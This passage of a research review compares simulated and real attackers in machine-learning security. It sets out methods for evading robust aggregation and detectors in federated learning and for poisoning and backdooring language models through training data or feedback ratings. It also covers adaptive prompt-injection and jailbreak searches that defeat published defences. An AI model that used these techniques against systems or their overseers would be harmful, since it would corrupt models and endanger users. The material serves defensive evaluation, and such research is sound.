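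The comparison has limits. Mahoney and Chan developed all the detectors in the table except SPADE, which they allowed 200 false alarms instead of 100. They had real traffic from only one server. The attacks still came from the laboratory, so the study can't show how the detectors would perform against real intruders.

A simulation of attackers may be unrealistic because of how it models honest users. The helpers in SafetyMix never give a wrong label, whereas even ordinary BlenderBot 3 users often disagreed with the crowdworkers. Trolls are therefore easier to detect by looking for disagreement in the benchmark than among real users, even if the simulated trolls are perfectly realistic.

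### How dishonest crowdworkers behave

In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) studied how people cheat in paid online surveys. They paid 1,000 people 20 cents each to fill in a 34-question survey about themselves and their recent online jobs. They left most of the platform's quality controls off to avoid discouraging cheating, and included two easy questions to check whether people were paying attention.

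Failing either check was common, with 432 people doing so. But of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave answers that were fully acceptable. Five experts sorted the other 665 workers into groups, and some workers fitted two of them:

- Fast deceivers typed gibberish or pasted the same text into every box. They made up nearly 60% of those who failed a check.
- Rule breakers gave partly useful answers, for example by listing three keywords when the survey asked for five. They made up about 65% of the flawed workers who had passed both checks.
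- Smart deceivers followed the format but wrote nonsense, such as "one, two, three" as keywords describing a job. They made up about 13% of all 665.
- Attentive-looking workers who gave valid answers but tripped over a check made up about 6%.
- Ineligible workers, about 2.5%, ignored the entry requirements, for instance by taking part when they had never done a job on the platform.

Fast deceivers resemble the scripted spammer who answers at random. Smart deceivers are harder to script because they tailor their answers to the checks they expect. They made up more than a fifth of the flawed workers who had passed both checks. A test population without them would make attention checks look more effective than they are.

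Many workers also began giving bad answers partway through the survey. Of the 665, 314 gave a bad answer to the first open question. Among the others, about 30% gave their first bad answer at the second open question and another 30% at the fourth, where the survey began asking about a second job. Workers were more likely to give bad answers to questions that took more effort. A script with one fixed error rate doesn't reproduce this change, and a defence that judges workers by their first few answers doesn't detect it.

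Gadiraju and colleagues did not run a simulated crowd alongside the real one, so the study tests only whether scripts describe people's behaviour. It also can't distinguish spite from boredom, because they inferred bad intentions from poor answers. Nobody in their classification systematically gave the opposite of the truth, but a survey about personal experience offers few chances to do that or detect it. The share of each type of worker would probably differ in another kind of task, where cheating has different benefits.

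### What carried over

| Comparison | What carried over | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and Yelp-filtered fake reviews | Wording still gave some clues when the detector trained on Yelp's data | The high accuracy, and the detector trained on paid fakes |
| Machine-made and human misspellings | TextBugger's success rate before spelling correction | Most of the spellings, and the benefit of clean-up |
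| Synthetic and human trick sentences | Training on imitations of human attacks | Training on word swaps, and their very high success rate |
| Random flips and human or web errors | One method's lead on both random and web errors | The pattern of mistakes, and how hard they were to handle |
| Simulated and partly real network traffic | The order of five detectors | The number of attacks caught, and the one-byte detector's rank |
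| Scripted and observed dishonest crowdworkers | Quick, careless answers | Fixed error rates, and the absence of cheats who pass checks |

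## Why can label flips and random noise understate a planned poisoning attack?

The direct comparisons of simulated and real attackers cover fake reviews, misspellings and honest mistakes, but they don't include any planned attempt to corrupt a model's training. The best evidence on planned poisoning compares crude scripted attacks with better-designed ones, but both kinds are simulated.

An attacker who flips labels contradicts honest people as strongly as possible, which makes the false labels easier to detect. Random noise is often easy to detect too, and when it isn't, it partly cancels out. An attacker who plans can avoid both problems by sending values that are all wrong in the same direction, with errors small enough to pass the defence. Each of these values does less harm than an undetected flip would, but it is not filtered out.

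### An average with twenty corrupt contributors

Suppose a server combines one number from each of 100 contributors. Eighty are honest, and their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 20 are corrupt. The server finds the median of all 100 values, drops every value more than 0.4 away from it, and averages the rest. In federated learning, an aggregation rule of this kind would do the same for every model parameter.

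Without an attack, the median is 1.0. If all 20 corrupt values are low, the median is the point with 50 values below it, and 30 of those are honest. Thirty is 37.5% of the honest values, and on a bell curve 37.5% of values lie more than 0.32 standard deviations below the mean, so

median = 1.0 − 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.936

The server now accepts any value from 0.536 to 1.336. It loses about four honest values at the top of the range and one at the bottom, which leaves roughly 75.5 honest values averaging 0.985.

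If the corrupt contributors send −1.0, the opposite of the honest mean, the server drops all 20 values and the result is 0.985. If they send 0.62, it keeps them:

(75.5 × 0.985 + 20 × 0.62) / 95.5 ≈ 0.909

The error grows about sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.091, even though each false value is far closer to the truth. The median is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many values lie below it.

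| What the corrupt contributors send | Plain average | Average with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.600 | 0.985 |
| Random values centred on 1.0 | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| 0.62 | 0.924 | 0.909 |

The filter is very useful against the crude attack, but against the subtle one it does slightly worse than no filter. It keeps all the false values and discards a few high honest ones that would have offset them. The attack also shifts the median, which lowers the server's limit from 0.6 to 0.536, so the corrupt contributors could send 0.54 and pull the result down to 0.89. They would need to know roughly the honest values' mean and spread and the server's threshold, but not any individual value.

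Training repeats this step many times. Over 100 rounds, errors of 0.09 in the same direction add up to 9. Independent random errors of that typical size leave a total of around 0.9, because their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The real difference would be smaller, because honest contributors compute their next updates from the altered model and partly correct it.

### A small shift that beat the defences

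*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this in distributed training, where many workers train copies of one model and a server combines the results. Earlier researchers had designed attacks and defences on the assumption that a saboteur must send values far from everyone else's. In this attack, the corrupt workers estimated the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, then all reported the same value a little to one side of the mean.

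They tested three defences. For each parameter, trimmed mean averages the values closest to the median. Krum keeps only one worker's update, the one closest to its neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then trims them. In the main test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 20% of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model's accuracy without an attack was 59.6%, and the last column of the table applies each fall in accuracy to that figure.

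| Aggregation rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | About 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | About 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | About 29% |
| Krum | 66% | About 20% |

Plain averaging did best, as in the example with 100 contributors. Baruch and colleagues still don't recommend it, because cruder attacks with very large values can easily ruin the average. Krum did worst because even the best honest update is far from the mean on some of the model's million or so parameters. A false update that is moderately wrong on all of them can look more typical than any honest one, and Krum then uses that false update in full.

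How far can the corrupt workers shift a parameter? Baruch and colleagues' answer is that their value should become the median. With n workers, of whom m are corrupt, they need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest workers whose values lie even further out, where the brackets mean rounding down. The preprint and later accounts then differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, give a formula equivalent to

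Φ(z) < (n − m − s) / (n − m)

where z is the shift in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below it. With 24 corrupt workers out of 50, s is 2, the right-hand side is 24/26, and z can be about 1.4. The preprint divides by all the workers instead of only the honest ones, which gives 48/50 and a z of 1.75. The later form makes more sense, since only honest values follow the bell curve. At 1.75 standard deviations, one would expect to find about one of the 26 honest workers further out, not two.

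Neither formula fully explains the results on CIFAR-10. With ten corrupt workers out of 51, the later formula allows a shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations, but the experiment used a shift of 1. The attack doesn't depend on the formula, though, because a false value can survive trimming without being the median, as 0.62 did in the example.

The experiments in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) were small. One NeurIPS reviewer called them oversimplified and noted that they omitted DRACO, a defence that makes no assumption about how corrupt workers behave. Another asked whether the corrupt workers in the tests had really lacked access to other workers' data. The published abstract reports similar damage on three image datasets with less than 25% of workers corrupt.

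The same method can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of an image as the trigger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 24% of workers corrupt, the backdoor got past all three defences, and the model misclassified at least 99.9% of the marked images as the attacker wanted. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so an attack like this would barely affect results on SafetyMix's clean test set.

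### What papers on defences test against

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 leading papers that propose defences for federated learning. About 40% of them relied on simple attacks such as random noise, label flipping or reversing the sign of an update, even though earlier work had shown that these attacks perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that several robust aggregation rules handle noise and sign reversal well.

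Khan and colleagues then retested three defences under harder conditions, usually with 20% of participants corrupt, a share that may be unrealistic for a large network of phones:

- Trimmed mean had 86% accuracy without an attack on images of clothing, when the data were divided very unevenly among participants. An attack that pushes updates in a fixed harmful direction reduced this to 59%. One that searches in every round for the largest shift the defence will accept reduced it to 51%.
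- FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and removes participants who deviate too much. Khan and colleagues designed an attack that stays close to the predictions. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in all but one of the test conditions, and it often removed honest participants instead. On a handwriting dataset called FEMNIST, it missed every attacker.
- FedRecover repairs a poisoned model after someone has identified the attackers. Even when none of them remained, its repaired models were 11 percentage points short of the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. Attackers whom FLDetector had missed reduced its performance further.

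Some of these failures depend more on the data than on the attack. FLDetector also missed every attacker on FEMNIST in a test without the tailored attack. The same attack reduced trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. About 30% of the surveyed papers used only MNIST, where a defence can look strong because the task is easy, whichever attack the researchers choose.

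Whether a crude attack merely exaggerates a defence's strength or also picks the wrong defence is a separate matter. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, tested several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with three of ten participants corrupt. These are the accuracies under random noise, reversed updates and a version of Baruch and colleagues' attack:

| Aggregation rule | Random noise | Reversed updates | Small consistent shift |
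|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 72.6% | 55.2% | 38.7% |
| Median | 71.3% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% | 47.2% | 59.0% |
| Plain averaging | 9.4% | 55.1% | 68.1% |
| RFA | 72.6% | 60.2% | 60.9% |
| FedTether | 72.4% | 60.0% | 68.5% |

The first four rules rank in the reverse order under the small shift compared with noise, although the gap between 9.6% and 9.4% is negligible. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, ties for first against noise and comes last against the shift. An engineer who tested only with noise could therefore choose the worst rule for a subtle attacker. In Mahoney and Chan's comparison of network traffic, by contrast, the unrealistic test still ranked the five serious detectors correctly.

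FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, reduces the weight of clear outliers and otherwise behaves like plain averaging, which explains why it does well in all three columns. But the attackers in the third column are also scripted. They act alone and do not respond to the defence. Al-Masri leaves coordinated and adaptive attackers for future work.

Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, tested attackers who coordinate. A central program collects the corrupt participants' updates, generates many replacements, and runs a copy of the server's defence on each. It then selects a replacement that gets as many corrupt participants accepted, and as many honest ones rejected, as possible. With 10% of participants corrupt, accuracy under a defence called MUD-HoG fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10%, the level of guessing, on CIFAR-10.

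The program draws its false values from between three and four standard deviations from the estimated honest mean, much further out than Baruch and colleagues' values. Values this far out are not subtle, but the program has checked that the defence accepts them. To run this check, the attackers must know which defence the server uses, and real attackers may not.

Shaaban and colleagues also propose a detector that restored accuracy to around 90% on MNIST. Like FLDetector, it compares each participant's update with a prediction based on that participant's history. Khan and colleagues had already evaded FLDetector by sending updates close to its predictions, so a detector that works against one planned attack may not work against another.

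### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

Most of these attackers control the updates they send, but a chatbot's users can only corrupt the data, because the company computes the updates itself. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this restriction limits the damage.

Earlier theory had found that the two kinds of corruption interfere about equally with how well a model fits its honest training data. Boudou and colleagues looked at generalisation, meaning how well the fit carries over to new data. Their measure is stability, which captures how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes. With f corrupt workers out of n, and leaving out constants, the extra instability is

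corrupted data: f / (n − f)

corrupted updates: at least √(f / (n − 2f))

With five corrupt workers out of 15, these are 0.5 and 1. With seven, they are about 0.9 and 2.6, so the gap widens as the corrupt share approaches half.

The difference arises because an attacker who controls the updates can watch the other workers, adapt its updates at any time, and send any values. A data poisoner has to choose a dataset before training starts, and the updates are still computed from that data, which limits their size.

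Boudou and colleagues proved that the gap exists only for one aggregation rule and a simple class of models, when at least a third of the workers are corrupt. In their simulations, it also appeared with smaller shares. These are worst cases on constructed data, and an average attack on a neural network may behave differently. Still, the theory is a reason not to apply results from federated learning directly to chatbot ratings, because they could exaggerate the danger there.

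But an attacker who controls only data can do more than flip labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes "clean label" attacks, in which every altered example looks correctly labelled to a person. SafetyMix's cross-checking of labels might not catch these examples.

### Poisoning through ordinary feedback

SafetyMix's trolls choose only labels, whereas a real chatbot user also chooses what to ask. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls only the prompts and ratings, so the model itself has to write every false statement. The attacker words prompts so that the model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes correctly, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the correct ones.

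Hillel and colleagues ran most tests on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a second model of similar size. The training set contained 2,000 rated examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. They tested whether the model had learned what the attacker wanted, first with a choice between two answers and then with open questions.

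| What the attacker wanted | Chosen from two answers | Given in reply to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | The model went back to its usual answers |
| False financial news | 81% | The model went back to its usual answers |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Those are large increases, but random guessing between two answers would pick the false one 50% of the time, so 51% means that the model had stopped favoring the true answer, not that it consistently chose the false one.

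The open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and the results on them are mostly reassuring. The two kinds of false fact had no lasting effect in training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when up to 40% of the examples were poisoned. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of the answers were false. Insecure code was much easier to teach, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

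The effect of an attack depends heavily on how much access the attacker has. When Hillel and colleagues placed false answers directly in the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of its replies to open questions. A simulation that lets attackers write the replies as well as rate them would therefore greatly overstate what an ordinary user can do. Simulating only flipped ratings, however, leaves out the attacker's choice of prompts, which this attack depends on.

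The training method also made a difference. Most of the tests used a method that learns from single ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies, the reported effects were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. Judging by these figures, the attack seems much weaker with direct preference optimisation, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

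A laboratory pipeline leaves out much of what a company does between collecting a rating and training on it. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards the researchers could not test. Two hundred ratings about the same invented animal might look suspicious, particularly if they came from one account. A company could also limit how many ratings it uses from each person, though an attacker could respond by spreading the ratings over several accounts.

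Average measures of quality would probably not reveal the attack, since the model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed. Two hundred false ratings would be only about 0.25% of the 79,000 that Xu and colleagues used from BlenderBot 3. That is too few to noticeably change how often users disagreed with crowdworkers, so the BlenderBot data can't rule out a small group of attackers with a specific target.

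### Number against share

In Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests on false news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One hundred were enough for a measurable effect, and the success rate was still 73% when honest examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. Benchmarks usually describe the attacker mix in percentages, which may overstate how much additional honest data weaken an attack.

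Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

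One likely explanation, which Hillel and colleagues suggest for their own results, is that most honest data have no bearing on the attacker's target. If a chatbot has 100,000 ratings and 250 false ones are scattered among them at random, about 0.25% of the ratings on any topic will be wrong. If the false ratings all concern a topic with only 50 honest ratings, 83% of that topic's 300 ratings will be wrong. Another 100,000 honest ratings on other topics would halve the overall share of false ratings but leave the 83% unchanged.

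Random flips don't have this property, so a benchmark that relies on them will make attacks appear to become harmless as the data grow. To test for a planned attack, the benchmark's makers would have to fix the number of poisoned examples as well as their share, aim them at one target, and measure the damage there. With a guarantee that covers every attack up to a given size, they wouldn't have to guess the target, but the guarantee would hold only under its assumptions.

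The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and honest text never contradicts it because the trigger phrase doesn't occur there, whereas many true statements contradict a false claim about a well-known subject. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In Hillel and colleagues' largest test, even 5,000 poisoned ratings, 20 times the 250 documents, produced the false answer to open questions only 16% of the time.

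## How far do defences fall when the attacker adapts to them?

Much of the best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from evasion attacks, which target a finished model rather than its training data. Since 2018, several teams have taken defences that did well in their makers' own tests, studied how each works, and designed attacks for it.

### Images and graphs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their makers had claimed the defences were robust even against an attacker with full access to the model. The attacker tries to make the classifier give a wrong answer by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the defences completely and one partly.

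The usual attack calculates how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Seven of the defences made this direction misleading or impossible to calculate, for instance by adding random steps. The developers' own attacks therefore missed images that could still fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found these images by estimating the direction instead.

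One of these defences converted each pixel's brightness into a coarse code. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated during its own training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The original figures had therefore made the combination look better than adversarial training alone when it was worse. Images designed to fool a different model had reduced the accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with less information.

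After this criticism, the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only well-known tools. Many of the defences' makers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out what would beat their own, so the attack was not adapted to the defence they were testing.

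*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in models that classify items by their links, such as research papers by their citations. Of 49 published defences, virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. Many were designed to filter out the kind of false links that one well-known attack tends to add. The paper tested seven of the most popular defences against adaptive attacks, and most did little or no better than an undefended model. One fell to 9% accuracy when the attacker could change 5% of the links. The first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another.

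Some defences survive adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice. However, adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, scales poorly to large models, and doesn't protect against attacks outside its threat model.

### Twelve defences for language models

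Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add wording that reminds the model what its task is or how to treat harmful requests.
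- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate classifiers that look for malicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker is supposed not to know about.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They most often used an automated search, in which a language model writes a candidate attack, the defended system responds, and a second model scores the response. The first model then uses earlier attempts and their scores to write new candidates, for up to 800 tries. For other defences, they trained an attacking model by trial and error. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

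Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with fixed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, the rate was 5% with a fixed attack and 96% with adaptive search. For the original Llama model, the rates were 35% and 100%. Retraining therefore blocked most of the fixed attacks that had worked on the original model, but very few of the adaptive ones.

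The table gives their results for other defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with two models used as the agent. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
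| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it showed that some defences were weak. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The results were most misleading for MELON and PIGuard, which appeared to stop the attack completely.

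Adaptation to the defence explains only part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive columns. The fixed attack was a single template, whereas the search could try hundreds of texts and needed only one to work. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, where the search could adapt only to the model, the success rate rose from 0% to 75%. It is fairer to judge a defence by comparing the defended and undefended models under the same search. On that basis, PIGuard, the most resistant filter, reduced the success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

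### What counts as a success

The success rate for the search is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task at least once in the 800 tries. The search can therefore have a success rate close to 100% against a defence that blocks 99% of tries.

Figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, illustrate the difference. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after n attempts would be

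1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real rate rose more slowly, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others. All the same, one model could be described as 95% safe or 37% safe, depending on how many attempts the tester allows.

The attacker's goal also varied. On AgentDojo, it might be to make the agent send an email the user had not asked for. Against StruQ, it was to make the model print a chosen phrase, which does no harm in itself. Against Circuit Breakers, it was to obtain dangerous content, and against Data Sentinel, to make the model do a different task from the one assigned.

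Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, and warn that the figures aren't necessarily comparable. RPO's 98% and StruQ's 100% come from different tasks and different definitions of success, so the lower figure doesn't show that RPO is safer.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the defences, even though its rows share one benchmark and one search method. Spotlighting was the worst defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best on GPT-5 Mini. The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that the filter accidentally made impossible. The researchers also note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, and the search ran only once per scenario.

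### People against programs

The human competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the human participants in all 29, but the search had only one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people attempted each one. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The evidence that a large group of people beats the search is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one skilled person does. For a company with many users, the large group may be the more relevant opponent.

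Most human attempts failed, with success rates ranging from about 0% to 44% across the combinations of model and defence. These rates are a bad measure of how well a defence works. With PromptGuard, 24% of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9% without it. A filter that can only block text can't make an attack easier, so the difference must come from chance or from who took part and how much they had learned by then.

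In a larger competition, most attacks failed but a large group of persistent attackers broke every model, which an average success rate alone would not show. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Only 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest.

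### Should the strongest attacker set the standard?

The 12-defence study strongly supports the narrow conclusion that a low success rate for fixed attacks puts no limit on what a determined attacker can achieve. The fixed attacks give the score, S(d), and the adaptive search gives a better estimate of the worst case, W(d). That estimate can still be too low, because someone may find a stronger attack later.

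Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a lot of computing power, and in some tests they also gave the attacker inside information. They didn't measure how often real attackers try that hard. In the tests against filters, the attacker's search used the filter's confidence in each verdict. Attacks on MELON with Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. A real attacker who hides instructions on a web page may never find out what the agent did with them.

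They reply that security engineers should judge a defence by the strongest attacker and assume that this attacker knows the design. The study aimed to find out whether each defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure in any lasting sense. Athalye and colleagues had taken the same position in 2018, arguing that a defence does not increase robustness by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

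The worst-case standard is right when a single success is disastrous or when one person can find an attack and share it with thousands. It is less convincing for nuisance attacks, where the defender mostly wants to reduce their number. Counting only the scenarios it broke, the search needed a median of 14 queries to break undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 37 to break MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign achieved almost nothing by the worst-case standard, but a casual attacker who stops after 20 tries might well fail against it, and someone who risks a ban with each attempt would face more than twice the risk.

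Nasr and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that filters can still be useful as one layer among several for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues also accept that non-adaptive attacks matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. But the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study needed few queries, which weakens the objection that they were unrealistically well equipped. Across the defences in the table, the median number of queries in a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 13 to 46, which a patient person could type in an afternoon.

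### Why the worst case is hard to find

For images, researchers can at least define the problem exactly. The attacker may change each pixel by up to a set amount and succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, and calculus shows which changes to try. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that none of this holds for language models. Any text can be an attack, "harmful" has no formal definition, and a sentence can't be made more damaging through a series of tiny changes. Automated search is therefore unreliable, and they point out that people were still finding attacks that programs missed.

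Scoring the results is harder too. Testers often use another language model to decide whether a reply is harmful, and that model makes mistakes and can be attacked. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model exploited such a weakness to earn high scores for text that didn't achieve the goal, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

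Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break with the average attack, but they see barely any progress against the worst case. They agree that several imperfect layers of protection, which some think may be enough in practice, have protected users. But they object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so nobody can be sure how much protection there is.

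The case for worst-case testing draws heavily on a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 studies of image defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* and *Position*, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote all but the 2018 study. This overlap raises some concern about the choice of defences to attack and about the wider conclusion that the field has made little progress. It doesn't undermine the attacks themselves, which either work or don't. In 2020, the makers of all but one of the thirteen defences confirmed that the attacks on them were effective.

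### What later tests found

Tests in 2026 mostly also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the gap was often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

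*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two automated attacks on undefended models. The better one succeeded 45% of the time against a small open model and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker would need access to the target itself. Such results depend on how good the attacker is, and a weak adaptive attack can make a system look safer than it is, just as a fixed attack can.

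Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this directly in November 2026. By then, fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models, and attacks collected from human competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The team, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker from 16 AI agents that work in teams and share notes. They then varied the model behind the agents. These are the shares of 100 scenarios that each attacker broke within 150 queries:

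| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% |

A tester with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. With the stronger attacker and the full budget of 320 queries, the share of broken scenarios rose from 13% to 34%, with no sign of levelling off. But the weaker attacker ranked the models in almost the same order as the stronger one, so it was a good guide to which model to choose, even though it was a poor guide to the size of the risk. Fixed attacks that fail against every leading model can't help a tester choose between them.

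These figures don't measure how often real attacks cause harm. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker a random and usually harmless goal, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor, which made the attack harder for the model to recognise. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models. In a separate test with those protections on, a version of their attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. The only earlier adaptive attack they could reproduce broke two.

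The result also makes two earlier claims outdated. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and in 2025 human experts were still the benchmark for programs to beat. A swarm of agents now succeeds against models that have become almost immune to attacks collected from human competitors.

### Defences that held

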